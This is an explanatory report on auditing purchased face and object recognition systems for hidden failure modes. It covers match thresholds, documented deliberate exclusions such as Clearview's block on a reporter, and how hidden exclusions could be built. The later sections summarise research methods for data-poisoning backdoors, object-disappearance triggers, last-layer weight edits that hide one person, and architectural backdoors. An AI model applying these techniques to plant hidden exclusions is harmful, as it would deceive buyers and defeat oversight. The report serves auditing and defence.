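# Auditing third-party recognition models for hidden failure modes and deliberate exclusions

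## What does a government buy, and where can it fail without anyone noticing?

A recognition model is software that finds or identifies people, objects or events in images or video. Police forces use these models to look for wanted people in crowds, border agencies use them to match travellers to their passport photographs, and towns use them to read number plates or watch for trouble on their cameras. Most of these buyers get the software from a company that collects the training images and trains the model, and they rarely learn much about what went into it. Auditing such a model means finding out which people, objects or events it fails to report, and whether each omission is accidental or deliberate.

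British police buy mainly from private companies. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, names NEC, Cognitec and Idemia as examples. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were running live face recognition by March 2026, and the Home Office plans to buy 40 more camera vans to extend it to all 43. In February 2026, the British Transport Police began a six-month trial of NEC's NeoFace M40 model in London stations. London's main force, the Metropolitan Police, plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho and more AI analysis of ordinary CCTV, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

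In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes the Traveler Verification Service, which federal agencies run with airlines and airports. It compares a live photograph of a traveller with stored images such as passport photos. Local police forces also rent number-plate cameras from a company called Flock. Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of a daily news digest on surveillance, lists a report that police in Plymouth unplugged their Flock cameras after the council voted to end the contract.

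### One face, step by step

Suppose a court has issued a warrant for a man, and the police have put his custody photograph on a watchlist, the set of faces they load into the system before they park their camera van. He walks towards the camera. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US body for forensic science standards, sets out the steps that must follow for the police to stop him, and they can miss him at any of them.

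The camera has to capture his face at a usable size. Current software typically needs 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. At 80 pixels, an ordinary two-megapixel camera covers a strip of pavement about one and a half metres wide. If he walks outside the strip, or behind somebody taller, no later stage of the system can make up for the missing image.

Next, a face detector draws a box around each face it finds in each frame of video. The operator can usually set how many faces it handles per frame, how small a face may be, and how many frames it processes per second. OSAC suggests 5 to 8 frames per second for a slow queue at a gate and 15 to 20 for a busy station. An overloaded system skips frames to catch up, and misses alerts as a result. The detector can also miss some people's faces more often than others', and a face it misses never reaches the matching stage. The Congressional Research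 Service cites a 2025 study, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, in which some systems that used older, non-proprietary methods detected 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects but only about 76% of darker-skinned ones in certain realistic scenarios.

The model then turns the man's face into an embedding, a list of numbers that police documents usually call a template. Training has adjusted the model so that pictures of the same person produce lists that are close together and pictures of different people produce lists that are far apart. Essex Police (2026) point out in their policy on live recognition that templates are proprietary to each algorithm, so a force that changes algorithm has to generate new ones from the original photographs. The numbers have no meaning outside the supplier's model, so a buyer would learn nothing by looking at them.

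The software compares this embedding with the embedding of every face on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. A blurred or old watchlist photograph lowers the score however good the model is, which is one reason OSAC recommends considering several images per person. If the best score clears the match threshold, the software raises an alert. An operator sees the face from the video beside the watchlist photograph, and officers on the street decide whether to approach the man. If no score clears the threshold, the software immediately deletes his image and embedding.

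Searches of old footage work the same way until the last step, when the software returns a ranked list of candidates for the picture a detective submitted. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, notes that these searches have two settings, the number of top matches to return and the threshold those matches must reach. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US standards agency, calls a search "investigation" if the threshold is zero and "identification" if it is above zero. With no threshold, the software always returns someone, and a miss means that the right person is too far down the list.

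### What the match threshold does

Two rates describe how well a system performs. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) covers people who are in the database, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers people who are not. For a live system, where each walk past the camera counts as one search:

TPIR = correct alerts on people on the watchlist ÷ all passes by people on the watchlist

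FPIR = alerts on people not on the watchlist ÷ all passes by people not on the watchlist

The miss rate is 1 − TPIR. In an invented example, 20 people on the watchlist and 10,000 people who are not on it each walk past the camera once in one afternoon.

| Match threshold | Correct alerts | Misses | TPIR | False alerts | FPIR | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 30 | 0.30% | 38% |
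| 0.60 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 10 | 0.10% | 62% |
| 0.65 | 13 | 7 | 65% | 2 | 0.02% | 87% |

Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.65 removes 28 false alerts but makes the system miss five more wanted people. The last column shows what the officers experience. To them, the system seems much better because nearly every alert is now right. They can't see the seven misses, which are known here only because the example is invented.

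The same trade-off occurs in real products. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), raising the threshold reduced FPIR from 1.20% to zero but also reduced TPIR from 93.8% to 83.1%. While FPIR is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of faces on the watchlist, because each one is another opportunity for a chance resemblance. The laboratory expects a watchlist a tenth as long to produce a tenth of the false alerts, with about the same TPIR. Either rate is of little use to a buyer unless the supplier also states the threshold and the watchlist size.

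Setting the threshold is a policy choice. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), national guidance for forces in England and Wales, suggests a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios and warns users and vendors that focusing too much on TPIR could produce an unmanageable number of false alerts. That is reasonable, since every false alert may lead an officer to question an innocent person. But the guidance sets no minimum for TPIR, so a force can comply with it while missing a large share of the people it is looking for.

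### Objects and behaviour

Most video analytics software has no watchlist and instead sends frames to an object detector, which draws boxes around things and gives each a label, such as person, bag, van or knife, and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the software follows a single bag for two minutes instead of finding "a bag" in 3,000 separate frames. A rule then turns tracks into events, such as a bag that stays put after its owner has left or a person who crosses a line on a station platform. If the confidence is high enough and the rule applies, an operator gets an alert.

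The weak points differ slightly from those in face recognition. A detector can report only the categories it was trained on, and a rule applies only inside the part of the picture that someone marked out for it. The confidence threshold, like the match threshold, trades false alerts against misses. Number-plate readers combine detection with matching. They find the plate, read the characters and then compare them with a list. Crow's Nest also lists a report of researchers who tricked Flock's readers by wrapping a car in adversarial patterns, which are designed to confuse a model.

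### Three kinds of gap

An ordinary failure is an unintended weakness in a model, perhaps because its training images included few people in headscarves or few scenes shot in the rain. A disclosed exclusion is a gap that someone created deliberately and told the buyer about. Essex Police, for instance, state in their published policy that watchlists will not in general include victims or witnesses. A hidden exclusion is a deliberate gap that the buyer does not know about.

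A recognition system might never raise an alert for a particular man because his watchlist photograph is ten years old, because a written policy keeps him off the list as a witness, or because an engineer added a line of code that discards any match to his face. These cases can look identical to someone watching from the street. They differ in what somebody intended and what the buyer knows, neither of which appears in the system's output.

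Each kind of gap can occur in any of five places. Two of these are the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, and the surrounding code, which is everything that carries pictures into the model and results out of it.

| Place | Ordinary failure | Disclosed exclusion | Hidden exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Too few examples of some faces, clothes or weather | Supplier states that it trained on adults only | Someone removes or mislabels pictures of a chosen object |
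| Weights | Two pictures of one person give distant embeddings | Supplier retrains the model to drop a category, and documents it | A backdoor: planted behaviour that appears only on inputs its author chose |
| Surrounding code | A bug, or dropped frames under load | A documented filter ignores staff in uniform | An undocumented filter discards alerts for one face |
| Settings | Threshold too high for the light at that site | Written policy sets a stricter threshold for one watchlist | Someone sets a threshold for one person that no score can reach |
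| Database | Old or blurred photograph | Policy leaves out a group of people | Someone deletes an entry or swaps the photograph |

The supplier controls the training data, the weights and normally most of the code. The buyer usually controls the watchlist and many of the settings, so a hidden exclusion is possible even if the supplier is honest. Settings deserve more suspicion than they tend to get. OSAC sensibly recommends that a system let its users configure the alert threshold and the alert response separately for each watchlist or even each person, since officers should treat a missing child differently from a fugitive. The same control would let somebody with administrator access suppress alerts for one person without changing the model.

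### Misses leave no record

Every alert reaches a human being. If the software has picked the wrong person, an officer compares the two pictures or speaks to the person, finds the mistake and records it. These records give a count of false alerts, though an imperfect one, because operators sometimes reject a correct match. When the software misses a wanted man, it raises no alert and deletes his image, so the officers beside the van don't know there is a mistake to record. OSAC's guidance states that there is "no way to count" the people on an operational watchlist whom the system misses.

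The deletion rule protects the privacy of everyone else in the street, as intended, but it also destroys the closest thing to evidence of a miss. Essex Police and the British Transport Police both keep the raw video for 31 days, so a miss could still be discovered, but only if someone had a reason to search the video for that particular man.

The Metropolitan Police's public log of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has columns for true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but none for people on the watchlist whom the software missed. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has the same gap. On 27 February 2026, the London cameras in Brixton Road logged about 41,200 faces and 25 alerts. At Oxford Circus on 12 February, they logged about 41,000 faces and nine alerts, with the same threshold and a watchlist of almost the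 same size. Fewer wanted people may go to Oxford Circus, or the crowd may have been thicker there and the software missed more of them. There were no alerts at all in Leytonstone on 5 August or in Shoreditch on 21 August, and the log doesn't show whether wanted people were absent or the software failed to spot them. The number of faces seen may also be too low. OSAC warns that when this number comes from the software's own detector, it leaves out people the detector overlooked.

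Public claims about accuracy mostly concern visible errors. POST reports that accuracy is assessed primarily by the rate of false positives. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 of its alerts, out of 180,000 faces, were correct. The system could have missed another 61 wanted people without changing that figure. A disappointing result is just as hard to interpret. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that the railway police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, which led to one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Those results could mean that very few passengers were wanted, or that the system missed most of those who were.

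Testers can get round this problem by knowing in advance who will walk past. The College of Policing says that forces can measure TPIR only by "seeding", which means putting volunteers, often their own officers, on a special watchlist and sending them through the crowd. The National Physical Laboratory based its Corsight figures on footage of 401 volunteers wearing barcoded badges. Staff scanned the badges each time the volunteers walked past the cameras, so the laboratory knew how many alerts there should have been.

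This works reasonably well for ordinary failures, because poor light or a badly placed camera affects volunteers and fugitives alike. It works much less well when someone has deliberately made the system miss one person. Suppose all 18,000 people on a watchlist walked past a camera once. Excluding one of them would lower TPIR by less than 0.006 of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. In a real test, that person would not be among the volunteers, so the measured rate would not change.

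## Have recognition systems excluded people on purpose?

Yes, several have, and the company or government responsible has usually said so. The clearest case of a supplier quietly excluding people involves Clearview AI, a US company that copied billions of photographs from websites and sells police a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a picture and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from.

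### Clearview and the reporter

Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, began investigating Clearview in the autumn of 2019. The company wouldn't talk to her, so she asked police officers who used the app to search for her face. In a talk at UVA Law, she described a detective in Gainesville, Florida, who offered to run a sample search but stopped replying after she sent her photograph. Other officers also stopped responding. A detective in Texas finally explained why. According to the New Statesman review of Hill's book, Clearview's technical support had phoned him within seconds of the upload to ask why he was searching for a *New York Times* reporter.

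Clearview had put an alert on Hill's face, so it knew whenever a customer searched for her. An alert alone doesn't change what the officer sees, but Hill has also described a block. In *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, an interview on the US radio programme Fresh Air, she said that Clearview "blocked my face for a while from having any results". Clearview did have photos of her, because the app returned about 160 when its co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, later ran her face through it himself.

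Hill does not say where in the system the block was. It seems much more likely to have been in the surrounding code or the database than in the model's weights, since the company needed it only temporarily and could evidently lift it. The alert also required software that recognised her face in an upload, and that software would need only one more instruction to discard the results.

It is also unclear whether anyone told the police about the block. They knew about the alert because Clearview called them. If nobody told them about the block, Clearview had put a hidden exclusion in a product that police were using, to protect itself from a journalist.

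### Faces that Clearview has agreed to hide

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under Illinois's unusually strict law on biometric data. According to the ACLU's case page, a court signed a consent order ending the case on 11 May 2022. Illinois residents can now have their faces blocked from Clearview's search results, including results shown to the police.

A guide from the law firm Edelson, *You Have the Right to Block Yourself from Clearview AI's Face Recognition*, explains the procedure for Illinois residents. They confirm that they live in the state, give a working email address and upload a photograph, but don't have to show identification or give a name. Clearview then searches its database for other photographs of that face and stops them from appearing in customers' searches.

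Courthouse News reported that Illinois police lost all access to Clearview for five years, while federal agencies and police in other states kept it. The people most likely to encounter the block are therefore investigators such as an FBI agent or an Indiana detective looking for someone from Chicago.

The block uses the same face matching as the product, so it has the same weaknesses. An old or blurred photograph of the resident stays searchable if the model fails to recognise it, and the model may also hide a similar-looking stranger who never asked to be blocked. Clearview promised only its best efforts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Clearview and ACLU Reach Settlement to Limit Access to Photo Database* (2022).

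Residents of California, Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia can go further and ask Clearview to delete their data, Hill told Fresh Air. If Clearview keeps a photograph but hides it, an auditor's test search for that person counts as a miss and lowers the true positive identification rate. Once Clearview deletes the photograph, the person no longer counts towards that rate, so a supplier could delete thousands of people without lowering its measured accuracy.

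Clearview had tried a cruder exclusion earlier. In 2020, its lawyers told an Illinois court that it had blocked every photo whose location data placed it in the state, according to a blog post by the security company Sophos, *Clearview AI won't sell vast faceprint collection to private companies*. The block depended on where a photo was taken, regardless of who was in it, so it might exclude a tourist photographed in Chicago but miss a lifelong Illinois resident with holiday pictures from Florida.

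### Children and gorillas

PimEyes, a face search engine that anyone can use, blocked searches for minors' faces after Hill wrote about the threat that such tools pose to children, she said in Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties*. Hill had once searched for her daughter, then five, and the site found a photograph that Hill had forgotten was online.

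PimEyes has no record of the age of the person in an uploaded picture, so its block on searches for children presumably relies on software that estimates age. These estimates are least reliable near the cut-off, so the block will probably stop searches for some young-looking adults and miss some older teenagers. Blocking a search also doesn't remove a child's pictures from the database.

Adults can also ask PimEyes to exclude them, by sending it a photograph of their face. The Cook County State's Attorney's Office (2024) warned Illinois residents not to give their names as well, because the company's opt-out process contradicted its privacy policy on that point.

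Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures and lets users search them by subject, excluded a category rather than a person. In 2015, it labelled photographs of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and removed the label. When *Wired* tested it in 2018, the app still found no gorillas in a collection that contained them, and the *New York Times* got the same result in 2023. Google may have restored the label since.

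Here an ordinary failure led to a deliberate exclusion. Google stopped the offensive mistake by giving up the correct answers too, which was a reasonable tradeoff in an app for family photographs. A company that sells video analytics might be tempted to exclude a category such as knives because it produces embarrassing false alarms, and its customers would need to know about the exclusion.

### Undercover officers and witnesses

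Australia's government runs services that check people against official identity records. A bank can check whether the details on a driving licence match the original record, and a government agency can check whether a face matches the photograph on a particular document. A third service compares one face with many records. Parliament of Australia's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023* (2023) permits the use of this third service only to protect a "shielded person" or someone associated with one. Shielded persons include witnesses under official protection and people authorised to use an assumed identity, such as undercover police officers.

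The government's explanation of the bill, Parliament of Australia's *Identity Verification Services Bill 2023 Explanatory Memorandum* (2023), gives the example of a police officer about to infiltrate a criminal organisation under a false name. The officer's agency submits a photograph for comparison with other agencies' records. This search, which the Act authorises, may turn up a licence in the officer's real name or one left over from an earlier undercover job. According to the memorandum, the agency then works with whoever holds that record to make sure that identity checks can't reach it. Paul Fletcher, an opposition MP, told Parliament more bluntly in *Second Reading* (2023) that the search shows whether databases could expose someone, so that their identity "can be scrubbed".

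Secrecy can protect undercover police. Suppose a gang has heard a policeman's name and suspects that its new recruit is that policeman. A friend of the gang who works in an office with access to face checks could compare the recruit's picture with the photo on the policeman's licence, and a match could get the recruit killed. More offices will soon have that access, because the government is preparing to open face checks to private companies, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *IVS Newsletter* (2026).

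A reply such as "record restricted" would be nearly as dangerous as a match, because the gang would learn that someone had protected the record. The safest reply looks like an ordinary failure to match. A lawful exclusion that works properly will therefore look to most users like a fault or sabotage.

The same newsletter describes an open exclusion alongside this secret one. A register blocks stolen identity documents from verification, although the owner of a blocked passport can still travel on it. When a bank clerk's check fails, the document could be forged, stolen or an undercover officer's, and the clerk shouldn't necessarily be able to tell which.

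This is acceptable because other people can find out about it. An officer needs approval and training to request a one-to-many search, and a senior colleague must endorse the request. The Act lets staff disclose protected information to the intelligence inspector-general, the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the anti-corruption commission for their official work. The government also publishes the number of searches. The Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2023–24* lists 74 in the year to June 2024, all requested before the new rules took effect, and its *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2024–25* lists none in the following year. Records may still have been hidden in that time, because an agency that already knows about its officer's licence doesn't need to search for it.

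The oversight has weak spots. Hamilton, Nielfi and colleagues at the parliamentary library noted in *Identity Verification Services Bill 2023* that the bill didn't define who counts as an associate of a shielded person, and that no single body seemed to oversee both the false identities and the searches that protect them. The minister can also delete sensitive parts of the annual report before Parliament sees it. Still, the law improves on what came before. According to Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, Professor Edward Santow told a Senate committee that the services had been running on a series of agreements to which the public was not a party.

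### Secret from users, or secret from the buyer?

| Case | Who decided | Who knew | Where the exclusion was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview, Hill's face | The company | Officers knew of the alert; unclear for the block | Unknown, probably code or database |
| Clearview, Illinois residents | A court settlement, then each resident | The public | Search results |
| Clearview, Illinois photographs | The company, during a lawsuit | The court | Search results |
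| PimEyes, children | The company | The public | Unknown, apparently when someone uploads a picture |
| Google Photos, gorillas | The company | The public | Labels |
| Australia, shielded persons | Police and record-holding agencies | Those agencies; oversight bodies can be told | Access to identity records |

Except for the block on Hill, which protected only the company, these exclusions protect privacy, children, people's dignity and, in Australia, lives. An auditor who treated every deliberate gap as a sign of wrongdoing would waste a lot of time and might expose a witness.

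Whether a gap was properly authorized and whether the buyer knows about it matter more than whether it is deliberate. One can be true without the other. An intelligence service might lawfully order a supplier in its own country to hide the faces of the service's agents. If the supplier then sold the same software abroad, the exclusion would be lawful where it was made but hidden from the foreign government that bought it. Or a police chief might have his brother's face removed from the system. Somebody at the buyer would know, but nobody would have had the right to approve it.

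An exclusion that only one employee knows about therefore shouldn't count as known to the buyer. A record should show who approved the exclusion, under what law, where it sits in the system and when it ends, and someone independent of the people who made the exclusion should be able to read that record. Most users don't need to see it, and an auditor may not need the names of the excluded people. If the software suppresses 40 faces but the record contains only 38 approvals, the auditor can ask why two exclusions have no approval.

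### Why a lack of cases proves little

None of these cases proves that anyone put a covert exclusion into the weights of a model sold to a government. Wherever the location is known, the exclusion was in the database, the results or the labels. That is some evidence that people usually exclude others in those places, because hiding a record is simpler than changing the weights so that the model fails to recognize someone. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone has ever changed the weights this way.

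How much comfort to take from silence depends on how likely such a case would be to come out. If p is the probability that a hidden exclusion of this kind exists somewhere, and d is the probability that the public would have heard of it by now if it did, then the probability after hearing nothing is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If p is, for illustration, 10%, silence reduces it to about 0.6% when d is 95%, but only to about 9.5% when d is 5%.

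There are good reasons to think d is low. False matches come out because they hurt people who then complain. Randall Reed, a Black man from Atlanta, spent a week in jail because Clearview's software had matched him to a thief in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He hired lawyers, who obtained the shop's surveillance pictures of the thief, and the charges were dropped. A man whom the software never flags has no reason to hire a lawyer. He may not know about the exclusion, and if he does, he benefits from it. A government that discovered an exclusion might also prefer not to reveal that it had bought the software.

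Hill's block came to light only because of unusual circumstances. Clearview chose to hide an investigative reporter who was asking police officers to search for her, and it drew attention to itself by telephoning those officers. An employee could at least stumble on a filter or a deleted record and recognise it, but an exclusion trained into a model's weights would not appear as a line with a person's name on it.

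## How could a hidden exclusion be built into a model?

The easiest ways to hide someone from a recognition system don't require changing the model. After the model gives a wanted man's face a high similarity score, a few lines of code can discard the result before it reaches the operator's screen. Clearview's block on Kashmir Hill probably worked roughly this way. Someone with access to the watchlist can achieve the same effect without writing code, by deleting the man's photograph or swapping it for a stranger's.

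A filter like this is reliable, is easy to remove and survives a change of model, but it leaves evidence that a person can read. The code has to store something that identifies the man, such as a record number or an embedding of his face. An auditor who can see the model's raw scores can compare them with the alerts. If a face scored 0.80 against a watchlist photograph and the threshold was 0.60, but no alert appeared, a later step removed the alert, and the supplier should be able to identify that step. Deleting a watchlist entry leaves a discrepancy between the watchlist and the court's warrants, and usually a log entry and an older backup as well. An administrator may be able to alter the log, so the auditor needs a copy that the administrator can't access.

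The other routes change the model itself, where there is much less to read.

### Poisoned training data

A model learns from examples, so whoever controls the examples can teach it to miss things. The crude way is to leave something out. If the people who label the training pictures never mark machetes, an object detector learns to treat machetes as background and misses nearly all of them. A tester who brings a machete will discover this within minutes. Leaving out one man's photographs wouldn't hide him from face recognition, because these models have to recognise people who weren't in the training data.

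A backdoor escapes detection in testing by staying inactive until its trigger appears. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first demonstrated this in image recognition, using a scenario that resembles a government purchase. A customer pays someone else to train a model, tests it on pictures the trainer has never had, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. Acting as the dishonest trainer, the researchers trained a model to read US traffic signs, but added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed limit signs.

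When the sticker was a yellow square, the model averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model, so a customer would probably have accepted it. It classified about 90% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

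They then retrained the model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as another company might do after downloading it. The retrained model classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a model that had never contained a backdoor, but only 61.6% when the sticker was present. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form, and a buyer comparing the two models' scores on ordinary signs would have chosen the one that contained it.

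Researchers have since moved from stickers to things people wear. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, describe make-up, hats and glasses as triggers for face recognition, and Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, mention a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacks that Wahida and colleagues discuss mostly let an intruder pass as an authorised person, but a wanted man could use the same kind of attack to pass as someone who isn't on the watchlist.

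The altered pictures are the clearest trace of this method, but an auditor can find them only if the supplier kept the training set and hands over the real one. Wahida and colleagues point out that the person who assembled the data may be the one who tampered with it. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the model that responded only when the sticker was present. However, they already knew what the trigger was, which an auditor wouldn't, and a model nobody has tampered with can learn similar shortcuts by accident.

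### Detectors that overlook an object

A backdoor can make an object detector mislabel an object, report one that isn't there, or miss one that is. The last is the closest to a hidden exclusion, and *ODPure* (2026) calls it an object disappearance attack. According to *BadDet+* (2026), Chan and colleagues introduced this attack in 2022, and Ma and colleagues later used a particular T-shirt as the trigger to make a detector miss a person.

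TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, built many backdoored models to test ways of finding them. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), shows a picture of several zebras, one with a small patch on it. The detector draws a box around every zebra except that one. Other triggers affect every object of a chosen category and can sit in the background, so a sign on a wall could in principle make a detector miss every van in view. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives missed pedestrians and misidentified items in security screening as possible consequences of such backdoors.

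A tester is unlikely to find such a trigger by chance. For models that label whole pictures, the TrojAI team made triggers that worked only on one category, in one part of the picture or in one colour. A tester who put the right sticker on the wrong object would see no effect.

Triggers are also harder to use on a street than in a laboratory. Many experiments paste the pattern into an image file, which limits their practical use, as *CIS-BA* (2025) notes. According to *BadDet+*, Doan and colleagues found that such artificial triggers carried over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs. A trigger printed on a T-shirt has to work at different distances, when the shirt creases and when the picture blurs. It also has to work in most frames, because tracking software can bridge a short gap in detection. Even then, it hides the wearer only from software that looks for people's bodies, so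 a police van running face recognition would still find the wearer's face.

These backdoors usually come from poisoned training data, which contains the same altered pictures. Wang and colleagues found another trace in the detector's intermediate predictions, where some categories became more or less common even for pictures without a trigger.

### Making a model fail on one person

Someone who relies on a worn trigger, such as a hat or glasses, to stay hidden has to wear it every day, and a border guard may ask him to take it off. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) showed in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* that his own face can serve as the trigger instead. They altered only the last layer of weights in a trained face recognition model, without retraining it. They needed pictures only of the person they wanted to hide, and they didn't need to know which photographs would be in the reference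 database.

The researchers used an open-source version of FaceNet, a well-known face recognition model, with two sets of weights, one trained on a collection of faces called VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace. They measured ordinary accuracy with Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with 3,000 pairs of pictures of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They also used SLLFW, a harder version in which the different people look alike. The people they hid came from a third collection, Pins Face Recognition. Each row of the table averages 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen person to hide.

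| Test | Training data | Pairs of the hidden person's pictures that the model failed to match | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | VGGFace2 | 97.41% | 99.35% | 99.32% |
| LFW | CASIA-WebFace | 97.67% | 98.30% | 98.33% |
| SLLFW | VGGFace2 | 99.48% | 94.85% | 94.69% |
| SLLFW | CASIA-WebFace | 99.53% | 92.75% | 92.68% |

In the first row, the drop in ordinary accuracy equals about two extra mistakes in 6,000 pairs. In the second, the altered model was slightly more accurate than the original. A buyer could not tell from these figures that something was wrong.

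Zehavi and colleagues then tried ten celebrities who should have been easy to recognise, including Leonardo DiCaprio and Emma Watson. When they hid one at a time, the model failed on 97.0% to 98.3% of pairs. When they hid all ten in the same model, it still failed on at least 96.4% of pairs for each celebrity. Ordinary accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, or nearly 30 extra mistakes in 6,000, so hiding many people might lower accuracy enough to be noticed.

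A related change made the model treat two people as one. It matched pictures of Morgan Freeman with pictures of Scarlett Johansson 98.5% of the time. For randomly chosen pairs of people, the rate was 94.8% on LFW with the VGGFace2 weights, but 77.5% on SLLFW. This could also work as an exclusion at an automatic passport gate, because a wanted man could travel on the passport of the person the model confuses him with.

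### Why average accuracy hardly moves

Each embedding can be pictured as a point on a globe. Photographs of one person form a small cluster, and the model reports a match when two points lie in nearly the same direction from the centre. To hide one man, someone could turn the globe so that his cluster surrounds the north pole, then flatten it so that height no longer counts. His points scatter in every direction around the centre, so the model treats two photographs of him as photographs of different people. A cluster on the equator hardly changes, because its points had almost no height.

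On an ordinary globe, many people would lie somewhere between the pole and the equator and suffer some damage. But FaceNet's embeddings contain 512 numbers rather than three, and with so many dimensions almost everybody lies close to the equator, whoever is at the pole. For two photographs at about the same latitude, the effect is

squared distance after ≈ squared distance before ÷ cos²(latitude)

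For a typical stranger, cos²(latitude) is about 511/512, so the squared distance between two photographs of him grows by only 0.2%, which rarely pushes the pair across the match threshold. If the hidden man's photographs were at a hypothetical latitude of 60°, cos²(latitude) would be 1/4 and the squared distance would quadruple.

The average also left out the hidden person's own failures, because in the randomised trials Zehavi and colleagues hid only people who were not in LFW.

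### How well would he stay hidden?

The exclusion does not hide the person perfectly. About 2.6% of his pairs still matched in the first row of the table, and a live camera takes many pictures of everyone who passes. If 20 comparisons were independent, he would have a 41% chance of setting off at least one alert. Successive frames look much alike, so the real chance would be lower, but using several different watchlist photographs would raise it. A stricter match threshold would make him less likely to be matched. On SLLFW, where the best threshold is stricter, hiding worked more than 99% of the time.

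FaceNet dates from 2015, and the products that police buy are newer and closed to outsiders. These experiments also compared still photographs, not people walking past a van. But commercial systems compare embeddings too, so the method may well work on some of them. A buyer would be unwise to rule that out without a test.

An auditor with a trusted copy of the original model could see that the last layer had changed. But the change could look innocent, because companies often adjust the last layers to suit a new task, a practice called fine-tuning. The simplest version of the edit also leaves a mathematical trace, a missing direction in the layer, but Zehavi and colleagues describe a variant that hides it.

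### Backdoors in the architecture

A model's architecture is the plan of its layers and the connections between them, which engineers fix before training sets the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor into the architecture. They added a path from the input picture to a late layer. The path did nothing until a small checkerboard appeared in the corner of the picture, when it filled the layer with large numbers.

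An honest user could throw away every weight, retrain the model on new pictures and still have the backdoor. The researchers tested this with photographs of 12 celebrities. After complete retraining, the model recognised them fairly well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the checkerboard was present. In one set of examples, it labelled everybody as Will Smith. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after full retraining, while a BadNets-type backdoor worked less than 2% of the time.

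This route is poorly suited to hiding one particular face, because the path has to recognise its trigger without training. Detecting a simple pattern is feasible, but recognising a man's features in any light and at any angle would be much harder. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also couldn't choose which wrong answer their model gave, but that matters little for an exclusion, because a man avoiding a watchlist doesn't need a particular wrong answer. The pattern would have to be on or near his face, because the matching model receives only the part of the picture inside the face detector's box.

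Reese and colleagues argue that architectural backdoors are relatively easy to find because most models follow well-known published designs, and a buyer can ask the supplier to justify any difference. This argument is weaker for face recognition, where the supplier may treat its design as a trade secret, leaving the buyer unable to make this comparison.

People are also bad at spotting such changes by reading code. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), researchers gave 14 reviewers clean and backdoored versions of two models that process images and text. Before the reviewers were warned about backdoors, most preferred the backdoored version of each model. After the warning, one reviewer found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found it in the other. Several wrongly flagged harmless parts instead. The study was small, but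 it suggests that a short code review is unlikely to reveal a backdoor to a buyer.

The delivered model may also be compromised even if its source code is clean. Suppliers often convert a model into another format so that it runs faster on the customer's hardware, and Childress and colleagues warn that a compromised conversion tool can add a backdoor. An auditor therefore needs to examine the file that the customer will run.

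### Who would use which route?

| Route | Who could do it | Access needed | What it could hide | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the code | Supplier, software subcontractor, insider at either | Code that handles the results | A person, group, object, place or time | Readable code, a stored identity, scores without alerts |
| Database or settings | Insider at the buyer, supplier with remote access | Administrator account | A person or listed group | Missing entry, log, older backup |
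| Poisoned training data | Labelling subcontractor, publisher of a dataset, insider at the supplier | Some training pictures or labels | A category, or whatever carries the trigger | Altered pictures or labels, if anyone kept them |
| Edited weights | Supplier, insider, upstream source of a pretrained model | Model file and pictures of the person | One person or a few | A file that differs from the original |
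| Changed architecture | Upstream author of model code, supplier, maker of a conversion tool | Model design or conversion software | Whatever carries a simple pattern | An extra path in the structure |

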